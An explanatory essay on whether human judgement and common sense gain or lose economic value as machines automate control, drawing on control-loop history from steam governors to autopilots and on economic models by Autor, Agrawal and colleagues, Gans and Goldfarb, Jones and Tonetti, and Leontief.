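# Will human common sense and judgement keep their value as control is automated?

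## From automating muscle to automating control

A steam engine can drain a mine or turn a mill, but someone has to decide when it runs, where it stands and how hard it should work. Industrial machines took over much of the muscle work of people and animals, but for a long time they left most of those decisions to people. Automation now extends to the decisions as well. People disagree about how this will affect the value of human common sense and judgement. Their value could rise because machines give each good decision a larger effect, or fall because machines come to decide as well for less money. People could also end up supervising machines that make the decisions.

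Judgement here means deciding what is worth doing and which action suits a situation, given what one knows. Common sense is the everyday understanding of the world and people that lets someone handle situations no rule covers. An attendant who stops a smoothly running engine because a child has wandered up to the flywheel is using common sense. An owner who weighs a week's lost output against the risk of running a worn boiler is using judgement. In practice, the two overlap much of the time.

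### The control loop and its layers

A control system senses the state of a process, compares it with a goal and decides what to do next. It can be a person, a device or a program. The Clerk Maxwell Foundation explains the idea with a car's cruise control. The system compares the car's speed with the speed the driver wants and adjusts the car's speed to reduce the difference, which engineers call the error. It then measures the speed again and repeats the loop.

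The governor on a steam engine ran the same loop without electronics. The engine's axle turned an upright spindle with two heavy metal balls hung from it on hinged arms. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and levers partly closed the steam valve. When it slowed, the balls dropped and the valve opened. A single linkage sensed the speed, compared it with the goal and adjusted the valve. The lengths of its arms and rods fixed that goal, the speed at which the engine would settle.

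James Clerk Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868) defined a governor as the part of a machine that keeps its velocity "nearly uniform". The velocity was only nearly uniform because early governors could not remove offset, a lasting error in speed after the load changes (Bissell, *A History of Automatic Control*). Suppose an engine runs at 60 turns a minute with the valve half open, and then a heavier load requires the valve to be three-quarters open. The governor's balls hold the valve there only when they hang lower, and they hang lower only when the spindle turns more slowly. So the engine settles at, say, 57 turns and stays there until someone resets the linkage.

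A governor also cannot choose the target of 60 turns. The miller chooses it, based on the quality of the flour, the price of coal and the orders waiting, none of which the linkage measures. Control therefore comes in layers. The governor holds a speed, and the miller runs a slower loop above it, feeling a pinch of flour between the fingers and resetting the governor to get good flour at a fair cost. This division is older than steam power. Cornelius Drebbel, who died in 1633, built a regulator in which a thermometer worked a valve on a furnace flue. Bissell notes that it had screws, which a person could turn to change what engineers now call the set point, the value the device tries to hold.

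### Two machine ages

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used this split between power and control to divide industrial history into two machine ages. In *What does the second machine age mean for our jobs?*, a 2014 World Economic Forum video, Brynjolfsson said that changing the world takes two things: "You need a power system, and a control system." The power system moves atoms around, and the control system is the intelligence to know where to put them. In their scheme, the first machine age supplied power systems, starting with the steam engine and later adding electricity and the internal combustion engine. People still had to direct that power, so human direction became more valuable. The second machine age automates control with computers and software.

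They were more certain about whether machines complemented or replaced people in the first machine age than in the second. According to a WBUR (2014) summary of a radio interview, machines now more often substitute for people. But in McKinsey's *Artificial intelligence meets the C-suite* (2014), which draws on conversations from the same month, Brynjolfsson called people "largely complements" for the machines of the first age and said that for the second it was "not so clear", giving examples of both. He still posed "Complement or substitute?" as a question in his slides two years later, *The Second Wave of the Second Machine Age* (Brynjolfsson, 2016).

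Economists call one input a complement to another if it becomes more valuable when the other gets cheaper or better. Suppose a mine owner has an engine that lifts 100 tons of water a day, and each ton lifted is worth a shilling to him. A good engineman, who knows when to run the engine and when to rest it, gets a tenth more out of it, which is worth 10 shillings a day. If the owner buys an engine that lifts 1,000 tons, the same skill adds 100 tons a day, worth 100 shillings. That is the most the owner would pay the engineman, who may earn much less if many other people could do the job.

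An input is a substitute for another if it becomes less valuable when the other gets cheaper or better. Suppose an engine with nobody at the throttle costs its owner 30 shillings a week in wasted coal and spoiled goods, and a man at the throttle prevents all of that loss. The owner will pay him up to 30 shillings a week. Then a governor that does the job equally well becomes available for 5 shillings a week. The owner will now pay the man at most 5 shillings, however good he is, and at most 2 if the cost of a governor falls to 2.

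The same governor can complement somebody else. Say an overseer's choice of speed is worth 10 shillings a week on each engine. If he also has to work the throttle, he can mind only one engine. With governors he can mind six, and his choices are worth 60 shillings a week. So whether machines complement people depends on the task and the layer. But six engines now need one overseer instead of six, so fewer overseers are employed unless cheap power leads the owner to install many more engines.

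### Automatic control before computers

The governor doesn't fit neatly into the idea of two ages, because it automated control in the middle of the first one. Attendants at first worked the throttle on James Watt's engines by hand, and Watt concluded that the attendants he could get would never be watchful or skilled enough. His partner Matthew Boulton saw a spinning-pendulum device regulating the millstones at the Albion Mill in London, and by the end of the 1780s the firm had put one on its engines. Adam Smith describes a still earlier case in *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A boy was employed to open and shut a valve on one of the first engines as the piston rose and fell. He tied a string from the valve handle to another part of the machine so that the valve worked itself, and went off to play. The story is only an anecdote, but an employer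 would not have kept paying a boy for long to work a valve that no longer needed him.

Machines then took over higher levels of control. Between 1907 and 1914 the American inventor Elmer Sperry patented ship-steering equipment with two layers of control, neither of which included a person. By Bissell's account, an inner loop ran the motor that worked the steering engine, while an outer loop used a gyrocompass to sense the ship's heading. Sperry also mechanized part of the helmsman's skill with an "anticipator", which eased the wheel back before the ship had finished turning, as an experienced helmsman does. He and his son Lawrence built an aircraft stabilizer, which they demonstrated in Paris in 1914, and by the mid-1930s a number of airlines used Sperry autopilots on long flights. In factories, the Stabilog, a pneumatic controller that its inventor patented in 1933, dealt with the old problem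 of offset by increasing its correction for as long as any error remained.

In each case, a person still decided what the machine should do, such as which heading the ship should follow, which route the aircraft should fly or what temperature the vat should hold. But the helmsman whose work was automated did not necessarily become the officer who chose the heading.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee were concerned with a change in how many kinds of situation a machine can handle. A governor responds to one quantity, and an engineer had to decide in advance what to measure and how to respond. In *The Great Decoupling*, Bernstein and Raman's (2015) interview with the pair for the *Harvard Business Review*, Brynjolfsson distinguished a stage in which people teach machines step by step from one in which machines learn by themselves and acquire skills that people cannot explain. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist,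 gave an example in an interview with McKinsey. To map every address in France, Google had someone circle the street numbers in a few hundred photographs. Software then found the numbers in 100 million others, in one hour according to Howard, without anyone writing down what a house number looks like. This matters because tacit knowledge, know-how that its owner cannot state as rules, had kept much human control work safe from automation.

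### Is there always a higher layer?

If people moved up a layer each time, perhaps they always can. This argument has some merit, because a control loop needs a goal, and if another loop supplies it, that loop needs a goal too. The chain ends with a person who wants something, at least as long as people own the machines and can reset them.

But the argument shows only that people keep one place, at the top. It doesn't show how many of them will work there, how well they will be paid, or whether people will keep the layers in between. Sperry's outer loop took over a layer of control that had belonged to a helmsman, and software that plans routes can take over the next one.

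Anthony Goldbloom, the founder of Kaggle, a company that runs data-analysis contests, gave human judgement an even smaller role in his interview with McKinsey. He said a machine-learning project needs somebody who knows what problem to solve, but after that it is best to get rid of the domain expert, who arrives with preconceptions. People would still decide what is worth doing, but the data would determine which action suits the situation. Goldbloom was selling an alternative to domain experts, which is a reason to treat his advice with caution. Still, it shows which kind of judgement might keep its value, and most of the people whom employers now pay for judgement are paid to choose actions, not to decide which problems to solve.

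Another way to defend a human layer is to name things that machines cannot do. In 2014 McAfee told McKinsey that he had never seen technology that could negotiate effectively, lead a team or work out what was going on in a rich social situation, and he expected these abilities to last. A year later he and Brynjolfsson gave Bernstein and Raman a list of high-end creativity, dealing with people and dexterity, but added that none of it was sacrosanct. Such lists record what machines could not do at the time. To show that some layer will stay human, one would also need a reason why machines cannot enter it.

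As people move up to higher levels of control, their instructions also become less specific. "Sixty turns a minute" leaves nothing to interpret, but "Run the mill at a profit" leaves nearly everything, including points the owner would never think to mention, such as not selling flour from mouldy grain. Whoever or whatever carries out the order has to fill these gaps with common sense. So the higher people move, the more they depend on the common sense of the machines below them. If the machines lack it, people will keep having to step back in to handle such details themselves.

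### What keeping pace could mean

Whether human judgement keeps pace with automation depends on what one measures. The first measure is the wage that judgement earns. The second is the share of total income paid to people for supplying it. The third is effective control, meaning whether what people want still determines what the machines do.

The wage paid for judgement can rise while its share of output falls. For example, a firm might produce 1,000 pounds' worth of goods a week and pay ten people 60 pounds each for their judgement, which is 60% of the output in total. After automation, it might produce 3,000 pounds' worth and pay the ten 90 pounds each. Their wage has risen by half, but their share has fallen to 30%. If the firm instead keeps only two of them, at 200 pounds each, the wage more than triples, but the share falls to about 13% and eight people earn nothing for their judgement.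 Someone who looked only at the pay of those still in the job would see a large gain and miss these losses.

The record for labour as a whole shows why both figures are worth watching. Brynjolfsson told Bernstein and Raman that the value of human labour rose for almost 200 years, even as machines did more of the work and the population grew fast. McAfee added that labour's share of American output held steady for many decades and then fell sharply after 2000. He cited a study by the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman that found a decline in 42 of 59 countries. In a 2016 interview for an MIT OpenCourseWare class, Brynjolfsson said that output per person had kept growing for some 20 years while incomes at and below the middle stagnated or fell, and that no economic law prevents a majority from ending up worse off. These remarks are a decade old and concern all labour, so they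 do not isolate what employers pay for judgement. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also allowed that globalization and social policy had played some part.

Control can separate completely from money. A manager who signs every order a program drafts, because he lacks the time and knowledge to reject any, may earn a good salary and control nothing. Conversely, an owner can keep control of machines that have made everyone else's judgement worthless in the market. It therefore matters which people keep control. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that as machines become better substitutes for human labour, workers lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on those who control the technology. If he is right, most people will eventually lose effective control as the market value of their judgement falls.

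How much control people have also depends on how directly they are involved in each action. In the most direct arrangement, a person approves every action before it takes effect, which is one form of what engineers call a human in the loop. In a less direct one, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, though this has its own problems. In the least direct, no person is involved while the machine acts. Someone may still have set the goal and may read the results afterwards, but they can change only what happens next time.

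The faster a machine runs, the further outwards people tend to move along this scale. An attendant can approve every stroke of an engine that makes 12 a minute, because there are five seconds for each. A controller that makes 1,000 corrections a minute leaves six hundredths of a second for each, which is too short for anyone to approve it. The owner must then slow the machine down, have the attendant approve corrections in large batches, or have someone only watch. People's role can also differ between layers of the same machine. A ship's officer may leave the steering motor to run by itself, watch the heading, and approve every change of destination.

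## The view that human judgement gains value

The economists who expect human judgement to gain value accept that machines replace people at many tasks. But they argue that somebody still has to decide what the cheap, fast machines should do, and that good decisions become worth more as the machines can do more. A bigger engine, for example, made a good engineman worth more to a mine owner because his skill affected everything the engine did. These economists think much of automation works the same way.

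### Polanyi's paradox

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was driving, which no one learns just by studying the theory of the car. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the MIT economist David Autor used Polanyi's remark to explain why computers had taken over some kinds of work but not others.

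A conventional programmer has to spell out every step that a computer will take. Multiplication is easy to program because its rules are explicit, and computers are now vastly better at it than people. Organizing a closet is much harder. Autor gave it, along with developing a hypothesis, as an example of a task that demands flexibility, judgement and common sense, which people understand only tacitly. He wrote that computers were often less sophisticated than preschool children at such tasks. A rule to throw out whatever nobody has worn for two years would discard a wedding dress, and an exception for things of sentimental value would work only if the program could recognize them.

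This explains why machines leave some tasks to people, but not why those tasks should pay better afterwards. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, added that automation complements labour as well as substituting for it. Most work combines several essential inputs, so when one improves, the others are still needed and become more valuable.

Autor illustrated this with the O-ring production function, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. It is named after the cheap rubber ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, one failed step ruins the whole product. If a job has ten steps and each goes right nine times in ten, the whole job succeeds about 35% of the time. A worker who raises the reliability of the tenth step from 90% to 99% adds less than 4 percentage points, because faults in the other nine still ruin most of the output.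 If machines do those nine steps with 99.9% reliability, the same improvement to the tenth step adds about 9 points. The worker's care is then worth about two and a half times as much as before.

Autor took his main example, bank tellers, from the economist James Bessen. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet banks employed about 550,000 tellers in 2010, compared with 500,000 in 1980. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third, but the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%, partly because of deregulation. The remaining tellers handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers and selling them credit cards and loans. However, tellers became a smaller share of the workforce, and Autor warned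 against treating the case as typical.

He also described how workers can miss out. A construction worker who is expert with a shovel but can't drive an excavator loses when excavators arrive. Even workers with the right skill may gain little if many other people have it. When house prices rose in the United States, so many people became estate agents that the agents' average earnings did not rise. Workers may also gain little if buyers don't want much more of a product when it becomes cheap. As farms became more productive, households spent a smaller share of their income on food.

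Workers who rely on common sense face particularly strong competition from other workers, because nearly every adult has it. A task that is beyond every machine on the market can still pay badly if almost anyone can do it. So even if Autor is right that automation makes common sense more valuable to employers, workers may gain little unless they combine it with something scarcer.

The argument from tacit knowledge has also held up less well than the argument about complements. Polanyi's paradox is an obstacle when programmers have to write down the rules for a task, but software that learns from examples doesn't need written rules, as Google's mapping of French house numbers showed. In 2015 Autor still called the challenges of automating judgement and common sense "immense". His argument about complements, that automation raises the value of the tasks it leaves to people, doesn't depend on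 why those tasks remain.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Whether human judgement gains value depends on which tasks are automated. In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States both did a lot of routine work. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock against specifications and computed prices. Computers then took over many of these tasks. The two jobs moved in opposite directions, though a forecaster who looked only at how much of each job a computer could do would have expected them to fare alike. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) explains why they diverged.

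Their model assumes that a worker can do every task at or below her own level of expertise but none above it, and that whoever holds a job must be able to do all the tasks in it that machines don't. When computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, the remaining problem-solving required specialized knowledge, so fewer people qualified for the job, and pay rose. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and were left with counting, stocking and weighing, which more people could do, and their pay fell.

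| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Adjusted for inflation, hourly pay rose 39% for accounting clerks between 1980 and 2018 and fell 13% for inventory clerks. Multiplying the number of workers by their pay gives a rough estimate of what each occupation earned as a group. By that estimate, accounting clerks together earned about 5% less in 2018 than in 1980, while inventory clerks together earned more than twice as much. So the wage for expert work rose while employers' total spending on it fell slightly, even though the American economy grew a great deal over the same period.

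Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. They measured the expertise in a task by its wording, taking words that are rare in ordinary English but reliably point to a particular field as signs of an expert task. Relative pay tended to fall in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones, and to rise in those that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones. Employment moved in the opposite direction, as the model predicts.

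These are correlations, and Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in accounting jobs. Clerks may have become so productive that they met all the demand for their work. Expertise also differs from judgement, and a measure based on rare words can hardly detect common sense, which people describe in everyday language. Autor and Thompson assume that practically anyone can do generic tasks such as greeting customers, but note that these draw on sophisticated abilities that machines still struggle to match. In their model, a task can therefore be hard for machines without earning workers a wage premium.

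Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, apply this reasoning to the current transition. If AI handles a doctor's paperwork and leaves her the diagnosis, the job becomes more expert and her pay should rise. If AI makes the diagnosis and leaves her to explain it to the patient, the job still calls for judgement, but of a less scarce kind. More people can do it, so pay should fall.

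### Cheap prediction and two kinds of judgement

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, analyse decisions instead of jobs, and separate each decision into prediction and judgement. Prediction supplies missing information, such as which disease a patient has. Judgement determines what to do once that information is known. AI makes good predictions easier to get, which should make judgement matter more. For example, a farmer gains little by working out what he would do in rain and in sunshine if the weather forecast is no better than a coin toss, but the effort is worthwhile if the forecast is right nine days in ten.

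*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models someone who uses a tool to improve a piece of work step by step. It distinguishes skill in carrying out an improvement from two kinds of judgement. Opportunity judgement is noticing what could be improved, and payoff judgement is knowing which action suits a given situation.

Take an engineer who is designing a pump on a computer. In each round, she notices something to improve with probability γ. If she does, she makes the change and gains M, which is the value of the improvement minus the cost of her effort. Then she looks for the next one. If she notices nothing, she stops. Let V be the expected value of the whole process before it starts. With probability γ she gains M and is then back at the beginning of a process worth V, so

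V = γ(M + V).

Subtracting γV from both sides gives V(1 − γ) = γM, and therefore

V = γM/(1 − γ).

An engineer with a γ of 0.5 makes one improvement on average before she runs out of ideas, while an engineer with a γ of 0.8 makes four. If M is 1, their work is worth 1 and 4. If better software raises M to 2, because each change takes less effort and turns out better, their work is worth 2 and 8. The software adds 1 to the value of the first engineer's work and 4 to the value of the second's.

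An employer who would once have paid up to 3 more for the second engineer would now pay up to 6 more, so her ability to spot improvements has gained value. The first engineer's work has also doubled in value, so the ratio between them is still four to one. The model therefore predicts that the gap between good judges and everyone else will widen in absolute terms but not in proportion. In the fuller version of the model, opportunities become harder to find as the work goes on, and later gains count for less than earlier ones. Both changes make the multiplier smaller, but a tool still adds more for the person who notices more opportunities.

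Some evidence for this view comes from a study by Florenta Teodoridis, cited by Agrawal and colleagues, of how Microsoft's Kinect affected researchers. The Kinect, a sensor for the Xbox games console, gave them a ready-made machine-vision tool. Teodoridis found that specialists in machine vision then published less, while generalists who were better at spotting uses for the tool benefited more.

#### If the tool finds the opportunities

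The calculation above assumes that the software leaves γ unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues make the same assumption, and mention only in a footnote that a tool that improves opportunity judgement could lead people to put in more effort overall. But software can also suggest improvements, and the formula then gives very different results depending on which ones the software detects.

If the machine catches 60% of what its user misses, the first engineer's γ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the second's from 0.8 to 0.92. With M at 2, their work is then worth 8 and 23, so the gap grows from 6 to 15. Human judgement gains even more value in this case because the person and the machine notice different things.

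Now suppose the software notices everything either engineer would have noticed, and some things neither would, so that anyone who uses it has a γ of 0.9. The work is then worth 18 whoever uses the software. The second engineer's skill at spotting improvements adds nothing, so the employer has no reason to pay for it.

#### Skill in carrying out the work

The tool reduces the value of skill in execution. In one version of the model, the tool's contribution to each improvement is the tool's quality divided by the worker's skill, so a worker with half the skill gets twice the help. Early tools may therefore narrow the gap between workers, and later ones may widen it again as differences in opportunity judgement begin to matter more than differences in execution. This pattern occurs only if workers differ enough in execution to begin with.

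Agrawal and colleagues think this could explain why studies of call centres and programmers found that AI helped less experienced workers most. They also point to hints of the later stage in two other studies. In a university debating competition, Roldán-Monés gave randomly chosen participants an AI tool. Weaker debaters made clearer arguments with it, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. In Kenya, Otis and colleagues found that AI business advice didn't help the lowest-performing small firms. Agrawal and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems fair because the debating scores weren't designed to separate judgement from execution, and rhetoric could count as either.

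#### When payoff judgement gains nothing

Better predictions can make payoff judgement, which is knowing what to do in a given situation, more valuable or less. A perfect diagnosis is no use to a doctor who doesn't know the treatment, so a doctor who knows more treatments should gain more from better diagnoses. But people put in less effort when a tool helps them, so the doctor who knows more treatments can end up gaining less from the tool.

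Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 100 if the doctor knows the treatment and nothing if she doesn't. Without the tool, she studies each scan closely, which takes effort equal to 30 on the same scale, and is right 80% of the time. With the tool, she only glances at the scan, which takes effort equal to 5, and doctor and tool together are right 75% of the time. A doctor who always knows the treatment nets 50 without the tool (80 − 30) and 70 with it (75 − 5), so she gains 20. A doctor who knows the treatment half the time nets 10 without the tool (40 − 30) and 32.5 with it (37.5 − 5), so she gains 22.5. (Both doctors make the same effort here for simplicity, but in the full model each would choose her own.) Both doctors benefit from the tool, but the better judge benefits less, because her knowledge is useful only when the diagnosis is right, and that happens slightly less often with the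 tool.

In the model, payoff judgement complements a tool if and only if the tool raises the success rate after people have reduced their effort. In Agrawal and colleagues' medical example it always does, because of how they assume the tool adds to the doctor's skill and effort. With another formula, which they use for convenience, the loss of effort exactly cancels the tool's help, and payoff judgement doesn't affect the tool's value. So whether knowing the right action gains value depends on how much people reduce their effort in practice, which can't be determined from the theory alone.

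#### Machines that work alone

The same model can be used to compare a person who uses a tool with a machine that works by itself. Someone has to set the machine's judgement in advance, through its code, training data or decision rules, so Agrawal and colleagues assume that it is at most as good as the judgement of a person who can adapt to each case. Small shortfalls in judgement compound, so a person with a γ of 0.8 makes four improvements on average, while a machine with a γ of 0.6 makes one and a half. To make up for this, the machine has to be much cheaper or much better at carrying out the work.

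They conclude that full automation may become less attractive as tools improve, because the tools raise what a person can achieve. This conclusion depends on the assumption that a better tool helps the person but leaves the machine that works alone unchanged. The same advance in AI often improves both. If the machine has a γ of 0.9, it makes nine improvements to the person's four, and human judgement no longer has an advantage. The model shows how much human judgement is worth while it is better than the machine's, but it can't show that human judgement will stay better.

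The model also covers who controls the work within a team. When tools do most of the execution, skill in execution is a weaker reason to put someone in charge, and control may pass to the people with better judgement. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of desktop publishing, which moved control from typesetters to editors. Later systems were so easy to use that individual writers could often run the whole process. But who should be in charge also depends on how difficult communication is, and in the paper's detailed worked example, better tools don't change who that should be.

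### O-rings and weak links

In Kremer's O-ring model, reliable machines make a careful worker more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that automation gives the worker more time to be careful. In their model, the qualities of all the tasks multiply together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks she still does herself.

Suppose a lawyer has one day for three tasks. The quality of each task equals the fraction of the day she spends on it, and the overall quality is the product of the three. Alone, she spends a third of the day on each, so the overall quality is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.04. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.3, slightly worse than she does with a third of a day. If it does one task, she can spend half the day on each of the others, and the overall quality rises to 0.3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.075. If it does two,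 she can spend all day on the third, and the overall quality rises to 0.3 × 0.3 × 1, or 0.09. If it does all three, the overall quality falls to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027.

The last task is therefore the hardest to automate, because a machine has to match what the lawyer can do with a full day to spend on it. This task is a bottleneck, meaning that it limits total output unless somebody does more of it or does it better. Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because automation raises the value of such bottlenecks. They conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the tasks a machine could do, overstate how many people AI will displace.

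They also find that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so firms may have to automate several at once to benefit, even when the machines improve smoothly. A worker could see little change in her job for years and then suddenly lose much of it. The rise in income applies only while automation is partial.

#### The effect on a whole economy

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti study how bottlenecks affect an entire economy. Jones often uses the example of matrices, the tables of numbers used in much scientific computing. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The computer on a desk today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near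 100 million times as productive.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. People and machines therefore compete within each task, but one task can't easily replace another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input or task can replace another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an unlimited amount of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks weak links.

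The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each earning the same, and a group of tasks that accounts for 30% of its costs is about to become free. Output Y, relative to its starting level, then follows the formula

1/Y = 0.3/A + 0.7/B,

where A is the amount of work on the tasks that machines will take over and B is the amount on all the others. Both start at 1, so Y starts at 1 too. Now let machines supply A without limit. The first term disappears, which leaves 1/Y = 0.7, and Y rises to 1.43. Infinite productivity at 30% of the work has increased output by just 43%.

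For any σ below 1, making tasks with an initial cost share s free multiplies output by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

This formula holds work on the other tasks fixed, so the 30 workers whose tasks became free do nothing. If they move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as everyone else, B rises from 1 to 1/0.7. Output then rises to 2.04 times its starting level (1.43 × 1.43), and the exponent in the formula becomes 1/(1 − σ).

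The difference between the two results matters only to the 30 displaced workers. Suppose the firm began with an output of 100, or 1 per worker, and all income goes to the workers. If the 30 leave, the other 70 share an output of 143, or 2.04 each. If the 30 switch to the remaining tasks, all 100 share an output of 204, again 2.04 each. Pay for the remaining work roughly doubles in both cases, but the displaced workers share in the gain only if they can do that work. Autor's construction worker with the shovel is in the same position.

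#### Why income moves to the remaining tasks

Suppose machines increase A only tenfold. By the formula, output rises by 37%, and the automated tasks' share of income falls from 30% to about 4%. The other tasks limit production, so the firm can't make full use of the extra automated work and would pay very little for more. The price of automated work therefore falls faster than its quantity rises, and the firm spends its money on the work that is still scarce.

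Computers have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of factor income in American private business (the share paid for their use) rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, we would expect firms to have spent a growing share of their money on it.

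Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 for their main results, though they can't observe it directly. Most estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower, because those estimates also reflect firms switching tasks from people to machines. The choice of σ greatly changes the predicted gain from AI. If AI did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity, output would rise by 19% with a σ of 0.3, by 50% with 0.5 and by 238% with 0.75. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit.

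That third is Jones and Tonetti's rough estimate of what the American economy pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. This includes a lot of judgement. If AI takes over all cognitive work, the weak-links model predicts that income will flow to the remaining tasks, but deciding which matrix to invert would no longer be one of them. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to stay with people for several decades are helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Most of these need common sense, and some need fine judgement, but they also need physical presence or another person's trust. So the model supports the claim that scarce human work gains value, but that work may or may not include judgement. Some economists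 expect the lasting bottleneck to be verification, which means checking whether a machine's output is correct and is what someone wanted.

### If the remaining tasks run out

A sceptic might accept all this but reply that the remaining tasks will keep shrinking until none are left. Each worker at a bottleneck may earn more, but that gain would end if the last bottleneck disappeared.

The past offers some reassurance. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Labour's share of income fell much less, from 65% to 58%, so each task still done by people came to account for more of total income. The task estimates are shaky, however, because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken them over by each date, a step they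 call "heroic". In their baseline, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to almost zero. The figures also cover all labour, so they can't show what happened to the pay for judgement.

Jones and Tonetti simulate three possible futures. If 3% of tasks always need people, machines become so abundant in all other tasks that labour eventually receives all income. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do every task, all income goes to capital. In the intermediate case, people always have some tasks left, but the proportion of tasks they do shrinks towards zero. Labour's share of income then settles at a little under two-thirds.

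Labour's income need not shrink as people do fewer tasks, as long as some tasks remain for them. This answers part of the objection, though labour's steady share in the middle case depends on the curve Jones and Tonetti chose for how hard the last tasks are to automate. Labour gets all of the income if people keep 3% of tasks, and none of it if they keep no tasks. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, the three growth paths look the same for the next 75 years, so we can't use current data to tell them apart. If all machines start to improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, the paths separate much sooner, and income under full automation becomes infinite before 2060.

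Another reply to the sceptic is that new tasks will appear. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarizes research by Autor and three colleagues, who find that new kinds of work create demand for scarce expertise and pay a premium for it. For example, new plants built in the United States during the Second World War seem to have helped local workers move into better-paid jobs that required more expertise. This is a good reason not to treat today's list of jobs as final. But it is hard to reconcile with the weak-links model, which has a fixed set of tasks, and in which an extra essential task could easily reduce output by adding another bottleneck. People will also keep the new work only if they can do it better or more cheaply than machines, which is the point in dispute.

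In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines across the board, but Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that, in practice, companies have strong economic incentives to direct their research at the bottlenecks. The weak-links argument makes this worse for workers, because it implies that spending concentrates on tasks that machines can't yet do. If human judgement came to account for half the cost of running a business, the people who supply it would be well paid, but there would also be an enormous market for automating it.

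Coey also suggests counting AI systems as digital workers, which companies can add by investing more, while the number of human workers grows slowly. In the weak-links model, human work keeps its value because it is scarce, and digital workers that could do the bottleneck tasks would end that scarcity. Coey admits that such changes are far easier to propose than to model, though the economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out a long-run case in which computing power can do all the work that growth depends on.

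## The view that machines replace human judgement

The economist Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in 1973, agreed that industrial machines had made human judgement more valuable, but he expected computers to reverse this. In a 1983 chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, reproduced by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), he argued that powerful machinery had needed people to control and guide it, and that competition for their labour had pushed up real wages for 200 years. Computers were now replacing people in mental work as engines had replaced them in physical work. Any worker who followed specific instructions could in principle lose the job to a machine. He concluded that human labour would become less important, as horses had when farmers bought tractors.

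Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes Leontief's 1982 description of the new machines as taking over "the functions of the human nervous system", that is, control.

### Horses and engines

For most of the nineteenth century, new machines did not reduce demand for horses, according to the forum post *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. A horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo along a canal as along a road, but cheaper transport led people to send far more goods, and demand for horses stayed steady or grew. Railways then replaced many long-distance coaches. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of coaches fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one in 1833. But trains left passengers and goods at stations, and horses had to take them the rest of the way. Horse employment in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States,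 the number of horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to a passage by Brynjolfsson and McAfee in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

The internal combustion engine ended this growth. Trains could replace horses only where there were rails, but cars and tractors could eventually do nearly everything horses did. The change took decades. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, but by 1960 the horse population was 85% below its peak.

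People can learn far more kinds of work than horses, which can only pull and carry. Commonweal points out that this doesn't invalidate the comparison, because what matters is how much of their work the new machine can do. A clerk who loses one task to a program can move to another, as horses moved from the coach road to the station yard, but this doesn't protect her if the program can learn the next task too.

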